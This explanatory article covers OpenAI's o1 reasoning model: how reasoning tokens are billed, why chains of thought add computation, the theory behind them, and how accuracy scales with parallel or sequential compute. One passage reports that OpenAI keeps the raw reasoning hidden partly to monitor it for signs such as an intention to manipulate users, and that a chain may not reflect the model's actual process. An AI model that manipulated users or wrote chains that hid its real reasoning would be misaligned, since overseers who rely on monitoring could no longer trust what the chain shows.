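# Inference-time compute in OpenAI's o1: what extra reasoning tokens buy, and on which tasks

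## What is o1, and what are reasoning tokens?

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, released as a preview on 12 September 2024 and in full on 5 December 2024. Earlier OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, began their answers immediately, whereas o1 first wrote out a long stretch of working, which OpenAI hid from the user. Models that work this way are now called reasoning models, and those that answer immediately are called chat models.

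o1 uses computation to generate reasoning tokens every time someone asks a question. This is called inference-time compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model. OpenAI reported that o1 became more accurate when it used more inference-time compute. The size of the gain, and whether it is worth the money and the wait, depend heavily on the task.

### Tokens and what each one costs

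A language model handles text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted o1's price per 750,000 words, and OpenAI's *o1* model page gives the same price per million tokens, so a token is about three quarters of an English word. The model processes everything written so far, computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds. The model produces reasoning tokens in the same way, except that they come before the visible answer and are for its own use.

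Each round costs a roughly fixed amount of computation. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and for each token the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early study of how model performance depends on size, gives the cost of processing one token as

C ≈ 2N + 2 × n_layer × n_ctx × d_model

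Here N is the number of parameters (excluding the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers), n_layer is the number of layers, n_ctx is the length of the text in tokens, and d_model is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token inside it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) counts all of N, but some designs use only some of their parameters to process a given token. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, therefore counts two operations per *active* parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 200 billion operations per token, no matter how hard the token is to predict.

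The second term in the formula is attention, the operation through which the model draws on earlier text, and it grows as the text gets longer. In the GPT-3 appendix it was typically less than 10% of the total, small enough to ignore. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an openly released model for writing code, derives the same two terms and keeps both. For a model of standard proportions, the two terms become equal when the text is about twelve times as long as the model is wide, so a model 10,000 numbers wide would reach that point at 120,000 tokens. o1 could write up to 100,000 tokens in one response. Attention may therefore have been a large share of the total in its longest chains, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that share without knowing the model's dimensions.

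For most requests, producing twice as many tokens takes about twice the computation. A given model can therefore put more computation into a hard question only by producing more tokens, either in one longer chain of reasoning or in several separate attempts.

### From a prompting trick to a training method

Researchers were already getting models to write out their working before 2024. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models record intermediate computations, chiefly when working with programs. The version that became popular was chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The prompt includes a few worked examples along with the question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys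 2 more cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the problem and the answer, 11, but a chain-of-thought example also shows the steps: he started with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 plus 6 is 11. Given a new problem, the model then tends to write its own steps before answering. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached the best accuracy recorded at the time on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the purpose and a second model to check its answers.

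Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, reported that even without examples, adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer substantially raised scores on arithmetic and logic tasks. Neither method changed the model itself.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of this trick and explained that the training was new. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post that accompanied the preview, that it had applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in this way to notice and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into easier ones, and change its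 approach when the current one was failing. The post illustrates these habits with sample chains but does not measure how often each occurs.

OpenAI has said much less about how it did this. According to the o1 system card, a safety report released with the full model, OpenAI trained o1 on public web pages and scientific literature, material licensed from partners, and datasets made in-house (OpenAI, 2024). The card omits the parameter count, which problems the reinforcement learning used, how attempts were scored, and how much computation the training took. The cleaner experiments on reasoning tokens therefore mostly use other models, whose workings researchers can inspect.

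OpenAI also keeps the raw reasoning secret, for several reasons given in its research post. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for warning signs such as an intention to manipulate the user. Such monitoring only works if the model can write freely, so OpenAI would not train the chain to comply with its content policies, and it did not want to show users a chain that had not been trained this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison took competitive advantage to mean that rivals could otherwise train their own models on o1's reasoning. He objected to the whole policy, arguing that developers who run complex prompts need to see how the model arrived at its results. Even full access might not show them this, since the system card calls it an open research question whether the chain accurately reflects what goes on inside the model.

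### One request, from prompt to bill

Suppose a programmer asks for a short script that swaps the rows and columns of a table of numbers. The model receives the request, say 75 tokens long, and starts writing reasoning tokens, which the programmer doesn't see. Each one depends on the request and all the reasoning before it. At launch, a request could take from a few seconds to several minutes, according to the documentation that Willison quoted. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The 2026 version of the guide describes o1's successors, but the accounting is the same.

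While the model works, ChatGPT shows a machine-written summary of the reasoning that is much shorter than the original. One summary that Willison reproduced, from a crossword puzzle, describes a mismatch between the first letters of two crossing words and a possible change from "LIES" to "CONS". Easy questions also produce reasoning and a summary. In an example from the guide, a later model is asked for the capital of France and answers in one sentence. The summary describes a plan to keep the reply brief and perhaps add a hint of the city's charm.

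When the reasoning ends, the model writes the visible answer. OpenAI says it taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the hidden chain in that answer. A sample usage record in the guide lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the user would read 162 output tokens but pay for all 1,186. Reasoning tokens are billed at the ordinary output price. According to a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens.

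Reasoning tokens also take up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can handle at once (200,000 tokens for o1). The model stops if it reaches that limit or a lower one set by the developer. This can happen before it starts the answer, and the customer then pays for the reasoning but receives no answer. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. In an ordinary conversation, the system discards the reasoning after each turn, so the model answers a follow-up question using its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it.

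### The o1 family and its retirement

"o1" can mean several different models, and their scores differ. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version, and o1-mini, a smaller and faster model that was strongest at programming. In its product announcement, OpenAI (2024) said it was "resetting the counter back to 1" because the models represented a new level of capability. It also said that GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses in the near term, partly because o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files. The scores that drew the most attention that day came from a third model, the full o1, which was still in development.

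ChatGPT subscribers got the full o1 on 5 December 2024. The same day, OpenAI began selling a more expensive subscription that included an expanded version of the model (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* calls this version o1 pro mode and says that it thinks longer to give more reliable answers. Outside developers received o1 on 17 December, in a revised version with a new setting, reasoning effort, that controls how much the model reasons. According to OpenAI's notes for developers (2024), this version used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for the same request, and it scored higher on nearly all the tests listed there. Because a newer model may reason less and still do better, comparing models is a poor way to judge what the tokens themselves contribute.

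OpenAI released o1's successor, o3, on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), skipping the name "o2" to avoid a clash with the mobile phone company. o3 replaced o1 in ChatGPT's menu for most paying subscribers that day, but developers could keep using o1 for another year and a half. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company gave notice on 22 April 2026 and set the shutdown for 23 October 2026.

| Model | Released | Shut down for developers |
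|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 28 July 2025 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 27 October 2025 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 (ChatGPT), 17 December 2024 (developers) | 23 October 2026 |
| o1-pro | 19 March 2025 (developers) | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | due 11 December 2026 |

The shutdown went ahead. By November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed o1 among its upcoming retirements, and *OpenAI API models*, a page on the independent tracker endoflife.date, records that support ended on 23 October. OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for customers who need a retired model. Everyone else has lost access, so researchers can no longer readily repeat the published measurements of o1.

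### Tests and scores

Four tests come up again and again in the evidence on o1.

- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students and a step towards the USA Mathematical Olympiad. A paper has 15 problems, so a single problem moves the score by almost 7 percentage points.
- **GPQA Diamond** is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which call for expert knowledge.
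- **MMLU** is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects.
- **Codeforces** is a website that runs programming contests. It gives competitors a rating based on their results against one another, so a model's rating translates into a rank among human programmers.

The most common score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt at each. A majority vote uses more computation, because the model answers each problem many times and only its most frequent answer is scored. OpenAI's tables label a vote among 64 attempts cons@64, short for consensus. Voting helps when the errors are scattered. If 40% of a model's attempts are correct and its wrong answers are all different, the vote will almost always be right, but if half of its attempts agree on the same wrong answer, the vote will usually be wrong even with 40% correct. For o1 pro mode, OpenAI used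 a stricter rule and counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right in all four of four attempts. A model with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would solve only about 41% of problems under that rule.

OpenAI's best-known charts of o1 plot its pass@1 score on AIME against computation, with computation on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances along that axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight rising line therefore means that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points. If ten times the computation lifted a model from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% would take a hundred times the original amount.

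## Why can writing more tokens produce a better answer?

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, and that work also has to fit into a fixed number of stages. GPT-4o and nearly all other large language models, almost certainly including o1, are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Within a layer, the model performs a huge number of operations at the same time, but the layers run one after another because each works on the results of the layer below. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so it could do about 96 rounds of work, each using the results of the one before, before it had to pick its next token.

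Writing tokens gets around this limit. Each token the model picks goes back into the bottom layer as new input and passes through the whole stack. This is the only way for results from the top of the stack to return to the bottom. A model that writes 1,000 reasoning tokens therefore runs through its layers 1,000 times, and each pass can build on results written in earlier passes.

### Tracking a sequence of swaps

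Suppose cups 1 to 5 hold balls A, B, C, D and E, in that order. Someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, and finally 1 and 3. Writing out the arrangement after each swap shows that ball E ends up in cup 1.

| Swap | Cups 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |
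| 2 and 4 | D B E C A |
| 1 and 3 | E B D C A |

A model can track a list of swaps by writing a row with the new order after each one. Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the model can produce it in a single pass through its layers, and it can keep adding rows until it reaches the limit of its context window. A model that answers immediately must work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which would cover 64 swaps in six rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

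By this count, a model with 96 layers could in principle handle an enormous list, but trained models fail much sooner. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on a similar task, in which each move could rearrange all five items. Models that answered at once mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among the five items, while models that wrote out the arrangement after each move solved the task.

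The second group had also seen more information in training, since its examples spelled out every intermediate arrangement. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave other models the same arrangements as training targets but did not let them read their own results back. Those models still did badly. Shallow models with the same extra targets did well on lists of moderate length when the task was adding numbers modulo 7, where order does not matter.

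Making a model larger does not remove the problem either. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave openly released reasoning models a related puzzle in words. When the researchers erased the chain of thought before the answer, accuracy fell to chance.

### What the theorems prove

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains as the number of intermediate tokens grows relative to the input length, n.

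| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve | Adding a list of numbers modulo 7 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory | No concrete problem known to benefit |
| About n | At least every regular language: any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one pass | Tracking the five balls, which have 120 possible arrangements |
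| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network |

For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at a rate of one token per step. The tokens record what the machine has done, and attention looks up the entries needed for the next step. The claim that a model without a chain of thought cannot track the balls for lists of every length depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

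Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They proved that T reasoning tokens are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer combines them. However many steps produced a value, the model can read it as input once it is written and use all its layers for the next step. Writing dots instead of intermediate results would not have this effect. When Wei and colleagues tested this in their work on chain-of-thought prompting, a model that wrote dots in place of steps did no better than one that answered directly.

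A Turing machine runs algorithms slowly because it has to move along its tape one cell at a time. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can use fewer tokens by simulating ordinary program instructions instead. Leaving out constant factors, a program that takes 1,000 steps on a normal computer could need up to a million tokens if the transformer simulates a Turing machine. The new construction needs about 100,000, which was o1's limit for one response, or 10,000 if the program does no multiplication or division. The proofs cover modified transformers, such as one with an added recurrent layer, so they do not carry over directly to o1.

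The limits on what a model can do without a chain apply to every transformer that fits the definitions, however it was trained, but the results on what a chain makes possible show only that suitable weights exist. They do not show that training will find those weights, or that a trained model will write the right steps for a given question. In the circuit proof, the weights already contain the circuit's wiring, and each input length may have its own model. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention.

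Trained models do depend on their chains, however. He and colleagues erased the finished chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then asked for the answer. Accuracy on AIME and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. A finished chain usually contains the answer, and a model can find it there whatever order the sentences are in. The test therefore shows that the model takes its answer from the chain, but not which earlier steps were necessary.

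### What reinforcement learning adds

A chat model can make an error at the third step of a long chain of reasoning and build every later step on it. Before o1, researchers often tried to fix this by asking models to check and revise their own answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) judged such prompting largely ineffective on reasoning problems. They trained a model specifically to revise, and its accuracy improved with successive revisions. But the model had been trained to revise only wrong answers, and it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones.

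OpenAI credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct mistakes, split up hard steps and change approach. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) observed something similar on a small scale. Their task was a kind of maze, a network with short paths, long paths and dead ends. A model had to find which of two end points was connected to the start. They first trained a small transformer on examples that showed a path to the goal with no wrong turns. On new mazes it often took a wrong turn, but it occasionally backed out and reached the goal.

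The researchers then had the model attempt 500,000 mazes, kept the chains that passed an automatic check, trained the model further on those, and repeated the process. After four rounds, the model wrote a valid route for 92% of mazes, up from 21%, and its chains had grown longer. The original examples contained no backtracking, but the model produced some by accident, and training on successful chains made it common. The experiment shows that people don't have to write backtracking into the examples for a model to learn it, though OpenAI's training is presumably far more complicated and few real tasks have a checker this good.

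Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model*, tried to classify what o1 itself does. They found six patterns:

- systematic analysis: studying the inputs and constraints before choosing a method
- method reuse: recognising a standard problem and applying its known solution
- divide and conquer: splitting a problem into smaller ones
- self-refinement: checking the reasoning and correcting errors
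- context identification: summarising the relevant parts of supplied documents
- emphasising constraints: restating the rules that the answer must obey

In mathematics and programming, o1 mainly used divide and conquer and method reuse. Two of the six patterns closely match OpenAI's description. None corresponds to changing approach, although one sample chain contains a step headed "Trying another way".

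This evidence is thin because Wu and colleagues classified only 20 to 30 answers per benchmark, the examples they print are only the summaries that ChatGPT displays, and they contradict themselves about which patterns were most common. Their scores are more informative. On 90 AIME problems, o1-preview got 44.0% right, while GPT-4o got 12.2% when it answered directly and 9.2% when it criticised and revised its own answers. The models may differ in other ways, so the learned habits may not explain the whole gap. Length alone doesn't explain it either, because o1's right and wrong answers used similar numbers of reasoning tokens within each benchmark.

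### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model can also spend extra tokens on separate attempts at the same problem, which is called parallel scaling. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is right is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
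|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 47.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 63.2% |

If each independent attempt has a small probability p of success, the model needs about 0.69/p attempts for a 50% chance of solving the problem, so it needs ten times as many attempts when p is one-tenth as large.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model scores 50% on a test because it always solves one half of the problems and never the other, repeated attempts won't help. A model with a 50% chance on every problem would get almost all of them right at least once in ten attempts. Real tests contain a mixture, so the gains come quickly at first and then level off. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting plateau, where each further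 problem often takes exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved.

A right answer among the attempts is also of little use unless something picks it out. A majority vote fails to do so when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and extra attempts then make the vote less likely to be right. If 30% of attempts are right and 45% share the same wrong answer, a single attempt has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote among 64 attempts has less than a 10% chance. With 1,000 attempts the chance is practically zero, even though hundreds of them are correct.

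Voting helped in some of OpenAI's own results but not in others. On AIME, a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3%. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, it lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%. That drop could easily be chance, but 64 times the tokens produced no improvement. GPT-4o rarely found the right answer on AIME, and voting raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

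A reliable checker can pick out a correct answer even if it appears only once among many attempts. If each of k independent attempts has probability p of being correct, the success rate with a perfect checker is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the o1 researcher Noam Brown gave Sudoku as an example of a problem where finding the solution may take a long search but recognising it is easy. He contrasted this with recalling a fact, where thinking for longer doesn't help.

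When right answers are rare, the checker has to reject nearly all wrong ones. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers will be right, and generating more attempts does not change that proportion. If the checker accepts just 0.1% of wrong answers, the figure is 91%.

OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many more programs than that and chose which to submit using the public test cases, tests the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362 without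 any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold. The model was therefore already generating better programs than the ones it submitted under the 50-submission limit, and the contest's judging could identify them.

Wu and colleagues found the same bottleneck on hard questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. They generated four answers per question with GPT-4o. Accuracy stayed below 15% when GPT-4o or another model chose the best of the four, but reached 33% when a person chose.

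### One long chain or many short ones?

The alternative to parallel scaling is sequential scaling, in which later tokens build on earlier ones. In August 2024, a month before o1-preview, Snell and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind published the best-known study of how to divide a compute budget between the two. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model without o1's kind of training, on 500 competition mathematics problems. To measure difficulty, they sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the model's success rate. Within each group, they tried different mixtures of parallel attempts and successive revisions, and a trained verifier chose the final answer.

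Spending the whole budget on revisions worked best for easy problems, but harder ones usually needed a mixture of revisions and parallel samples. Snell and colleagues suggest that a first attempt at an easy problem tends to be nearly right and only needs repair, while a hard problem may need a different approach. Nothing helped much on the hardest group of problems. Choosing the best mixture for each difficulty group beat plain parallel sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. That figure leaves out the computation needed to generate the 2,048 answers used to measure difficulty.

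In a second set of experiments, the verifier scored each step of a solution and the system continued only the most promising partial solutions. On easy problems, larger compute budgets made the results worse. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the search favouring solutions that the verifier had mistakenly scored highly. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing.

They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered only once, keeping the total computation for training and use equal. The small model takes less computation to train, which leaves more for its answers. The amount available per answer depends on how much the model is used. By their formula, the small model gets about 258 times its normal computation per answer if it generates 0.16 tokens in use for every token of training text, and about 16 times if it generates 22. Extra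 computation per answer generally gave better results on easier problems or under light use, and the larger model did better on the hardest problems or under heavy use. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best strategy also depends heavily on which model writes the answers and which one scores them.

The sequential method in the 2024 study revised a finished answer, whereas o1 checks its work inside one long chain. There is a strong case for o1's approach on some problems. In the maze task of Mirtaheri and colleagues, a model trained only on shortest routes could not recover from a wrong turn, so it had to guess correctly at every junction. Its chance of doing so matched 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), where d is the depth of the maze. At depth 5 this is 1 in 768, so the model would need about 530 attempts for an even chance of finding the route. At depth 10 it would need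 about 545,000. A model trained on complete searches, including wrong turns, solved the depth-5 mazes with a single chain. Each wrong turn added only a few tokens to that chain, whereas the other model had to start again.

The researchers also proved a general version for network problems of this kind, assuming another standard conjecture. One chain of polynomial length can solve them, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length does barely better than a coin toss. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern on tasks that require many simple steps in sequence. A vote among direct answers from Google's Gemma 3 improved accuracy only slightly and was far less accurate than a chain of thought using the same number of tokens.

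Other experiments favour parallel attempts. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared the two methods on QwQ, an open reasoning model, and on a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts were considerably more likely to include a correct answer than a series of up to 40 self-revisions. The two sets of findings are compatible, because these models had already finished a full chain of reasoning before they began revising. Mirtaheri and colleagues likewise concluded that once a chain is long enough for the task, it is better to use extra tokens for more attempts than for a longer chain.

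Rance and colleagues tested repeated revision across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and found that on average 53.8% of runs got stuck within the first four rounds, returning to much the same answers however long they continued. Stuck runs often gave wrong answers to problems that the same model solved in another run. Switching between two different models during a run reduced the share that got stuck by 21.2 percentage points. It also solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than parallel sampling with the same computation, which suggests that a second model can abandon a line of reasoning that the first keeps repeating.

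## How does accuracy grow with thinking, and how much of the gain is due to the tokens?

OpenAI published two charts with o1-preview in which AIME accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. One varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies test-time compute, which the launch post equates with time spent thinking. The horizontal axes have no numbers, so the charts do not give token counts, operations or prices. The post does not explain how OpenAI varied test-time compute.

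It is still possible to estimate the slope. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), worked out that each axis covers a factor of almost exactly 100, and a later version of the charts, on which OpenAI printed relative numbers, confirms this. Over that range of test-time compute, Ord puts the rise in accuracy at roughly 20% to 80%. As a formula, the line is

accuracy = a + b log₁₀(C)

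where C is test-time compute as a multiple of the amount at the left-hand end of the chart. Ord's figures give a = 20 and b = 30, so ten times the compute adds 30 percentage points. These are readings by eye. OpenAI's own score table gives o1 74.4% at the highest compute setting, so 80% may be a little generous.

To gain ten points on this line, the model has to multiply its compute by 10^(10/30), or about 2.15.

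| Accuracy | Compute needed | Extra compute for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 22 | 12 |
| 70% | 46 | 25 |
| 80% | 100 | 54 |

Going from 70% to 80% accuracy takes more computation than reaching 70% did. If the first dot on the chart represented 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem (an illustrative figure), the last would represent 100,000, which is o1's limit for one response.

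### Why the line is nearly straight, and why it must bend

A simple assumption about the problems is enough to produce such a line. Suppose each problem has a threshold, so that the model solves it if it spends at least that much computation and fails if it spends less. Accuracy at C is then the share of problems with thresholds below C. If the thresholds lie evenly along a logarithmic scale between c_min and c_max, that share is

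accuracy = 100 × log(C / c_min) / log(c_max / c_min)

This has the same form as the formula above, with b = 100 / log₁₀(c_max / c_min). A slope of 30 points per tenfold increase means that the hardest problem needs about 2,150 times as much computation as the easiest. On a 15-problem exam, each problem would need about 1.7 times as much as the next easier one, which is plausible for a contest whose problems get steadily harder.

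With a = 20 and b = 30, the line reaches 100% accuracy at 464 times the starting compute and an impossible 110% at 1,000 times, so the curve has to flatten once few unsolved problems remain. It probably starts to flatten earlier, because the number of problems is likely to taper off as difficulty rises rather than drop to zero at a fixed limit. If the model cannot solve some problems however long it thinks, the curve levels off below 100%.

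Real models have some chance of solving each problem, rather than a sharp threshold, and that chance differs from problem to problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out what this implies for repeated attempts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They tested Pythia, a family of small models, on 128 competition mathematics problems and confirmed that the failure rate on any single problem falls as (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The average failure rate over the whole set fell much more slowly, because a few problems had tiny chances of success. The shape of the average curve therefore depends on how the chances of success vary across the test.

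In one of the worked cases, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 1 in 10,000 for the hardest problem to near certainty for the easiest, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 31.8% |
| 100 | 56.2% |
| 1,000 | 80.2% |
| 10,000 | 97.6% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds 21 to 24 points, which would look like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, like OpenAI's. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts adds 17 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 2.

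Measurements suggest that real tests come fairly close to this. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted curves to results from models that had tried mathematics and programming problems up to thousands of times. In those fits, the number of problems with a small chance of success s is roughly proportional to s^(−0.65). This is closer to the s^(−1) that an even spread on a logarithmic scale would give than to the constant number that an even spread on an ordinary scale would give. Levi also included a ceiling on the share of problems that a model could ever solve, so the fitted curves can level off below 100%.

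These calculations concern separate attempts, whereas OpenAI describes o1 as thinking for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar line for a single chain of thought. It assumes that a task requires several skills in a fixed order. At each step, the model has some chance of choosing the right skill and some chance of applying it correctly. If either fails, the model has used tokens without making progress and tries again. Combined with a theory of which skills a model learns in training, these assumptions imply that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. A straight line can therefore come from one long chain or from many independent attempts, and we can't tell which from OpenAI's chart alone.

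The slope also varies between tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, predicts that extra compute helps most when the model is already moderately good at a task. It predicts small returns when the model is too weak, because more sampling mostly repeats its failures, and when the model already solves most questions. AIME was in the middle range for o1 in 2024, so its slope of 30 points per tenfold increase is not a reliable guide to other tests.

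### Straight lines and brute force

Ord thinks many people misread OpenAI's chart. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, he contrasts it with the chart of Moore's law, which shows the number of transistors on a chip growing over time. That chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means exponential progress. OpenAI's chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. Ord calls this a log-x chart and considers the rate of improvement it shows disappointing.

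Brute force, or simply trying again and again, also typically needs exponentially more compute for steady gains in accuracy. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. When the share of problems solved was plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, most of the curves were also nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by the visual-puzzle competition ARC Prize the day after o1-preview appeared, had made the same comparison. It describes how Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's examples. His accuracy also rose in line with the logarithm of the number of programs.

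Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since it had taken so long to develop, but he found little support for this in the chart. OpenAI's score table offers better evidence. GPT-4o scored 13.4% on AIME with a vote among 64 attempts, while o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt. If a GPT-4o solution is about 500 tokens, 64 of them total 32,000, which is in the range of a long o1 chain. This suggests that o1 used a similar number of tokens far better than voting did. It doesn't settle how o1 compares with brute force and a perfect checker, because some of GPT-4o's attempts may have been correct but outvoted.

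Answering this question would take a chart that shows several systems over the same range of compute. Ord asks developers to plot their models alongside brute force and human performance, and to include older models at overlapping levels of compute. He would be most impressed by a steeper curve or one that levels off higher. A curve that only shifts left would reduce the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which is welcome, but the compute needed would still grow exponentially as scores rise. ARC Prize similarly concluded that when a model can use a variable amount of compute, a single benchmark score means little unless the compute is also reported. OpenAI had fixed that amount for o1-preview and had not disclosed it.

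### What more samples bought

On AIME, o1 solved an average of 11.1 out of 15 problems (74%) with one attempt and 12.5 (83%) with a vote among 64 attempts. When OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts and ranked them with a model trained to judge answers, the average rose to 13.9 (93%). That score would have been enough to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

Each step added 1.4 problems but took far more compute. On the straight line in OpenAI's chart, a rise from 74% to 83% would take about twice the compute, while voting used 64 times as much. A rise to 93% would take about four times the compute, while ranking used 1,000 times as much. The comparison is biased towards longer reasoning, since the line must flatten somewhere in this range. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that sampling whole new solutions was a poor substitute for longer reasoning while the latter still helped.

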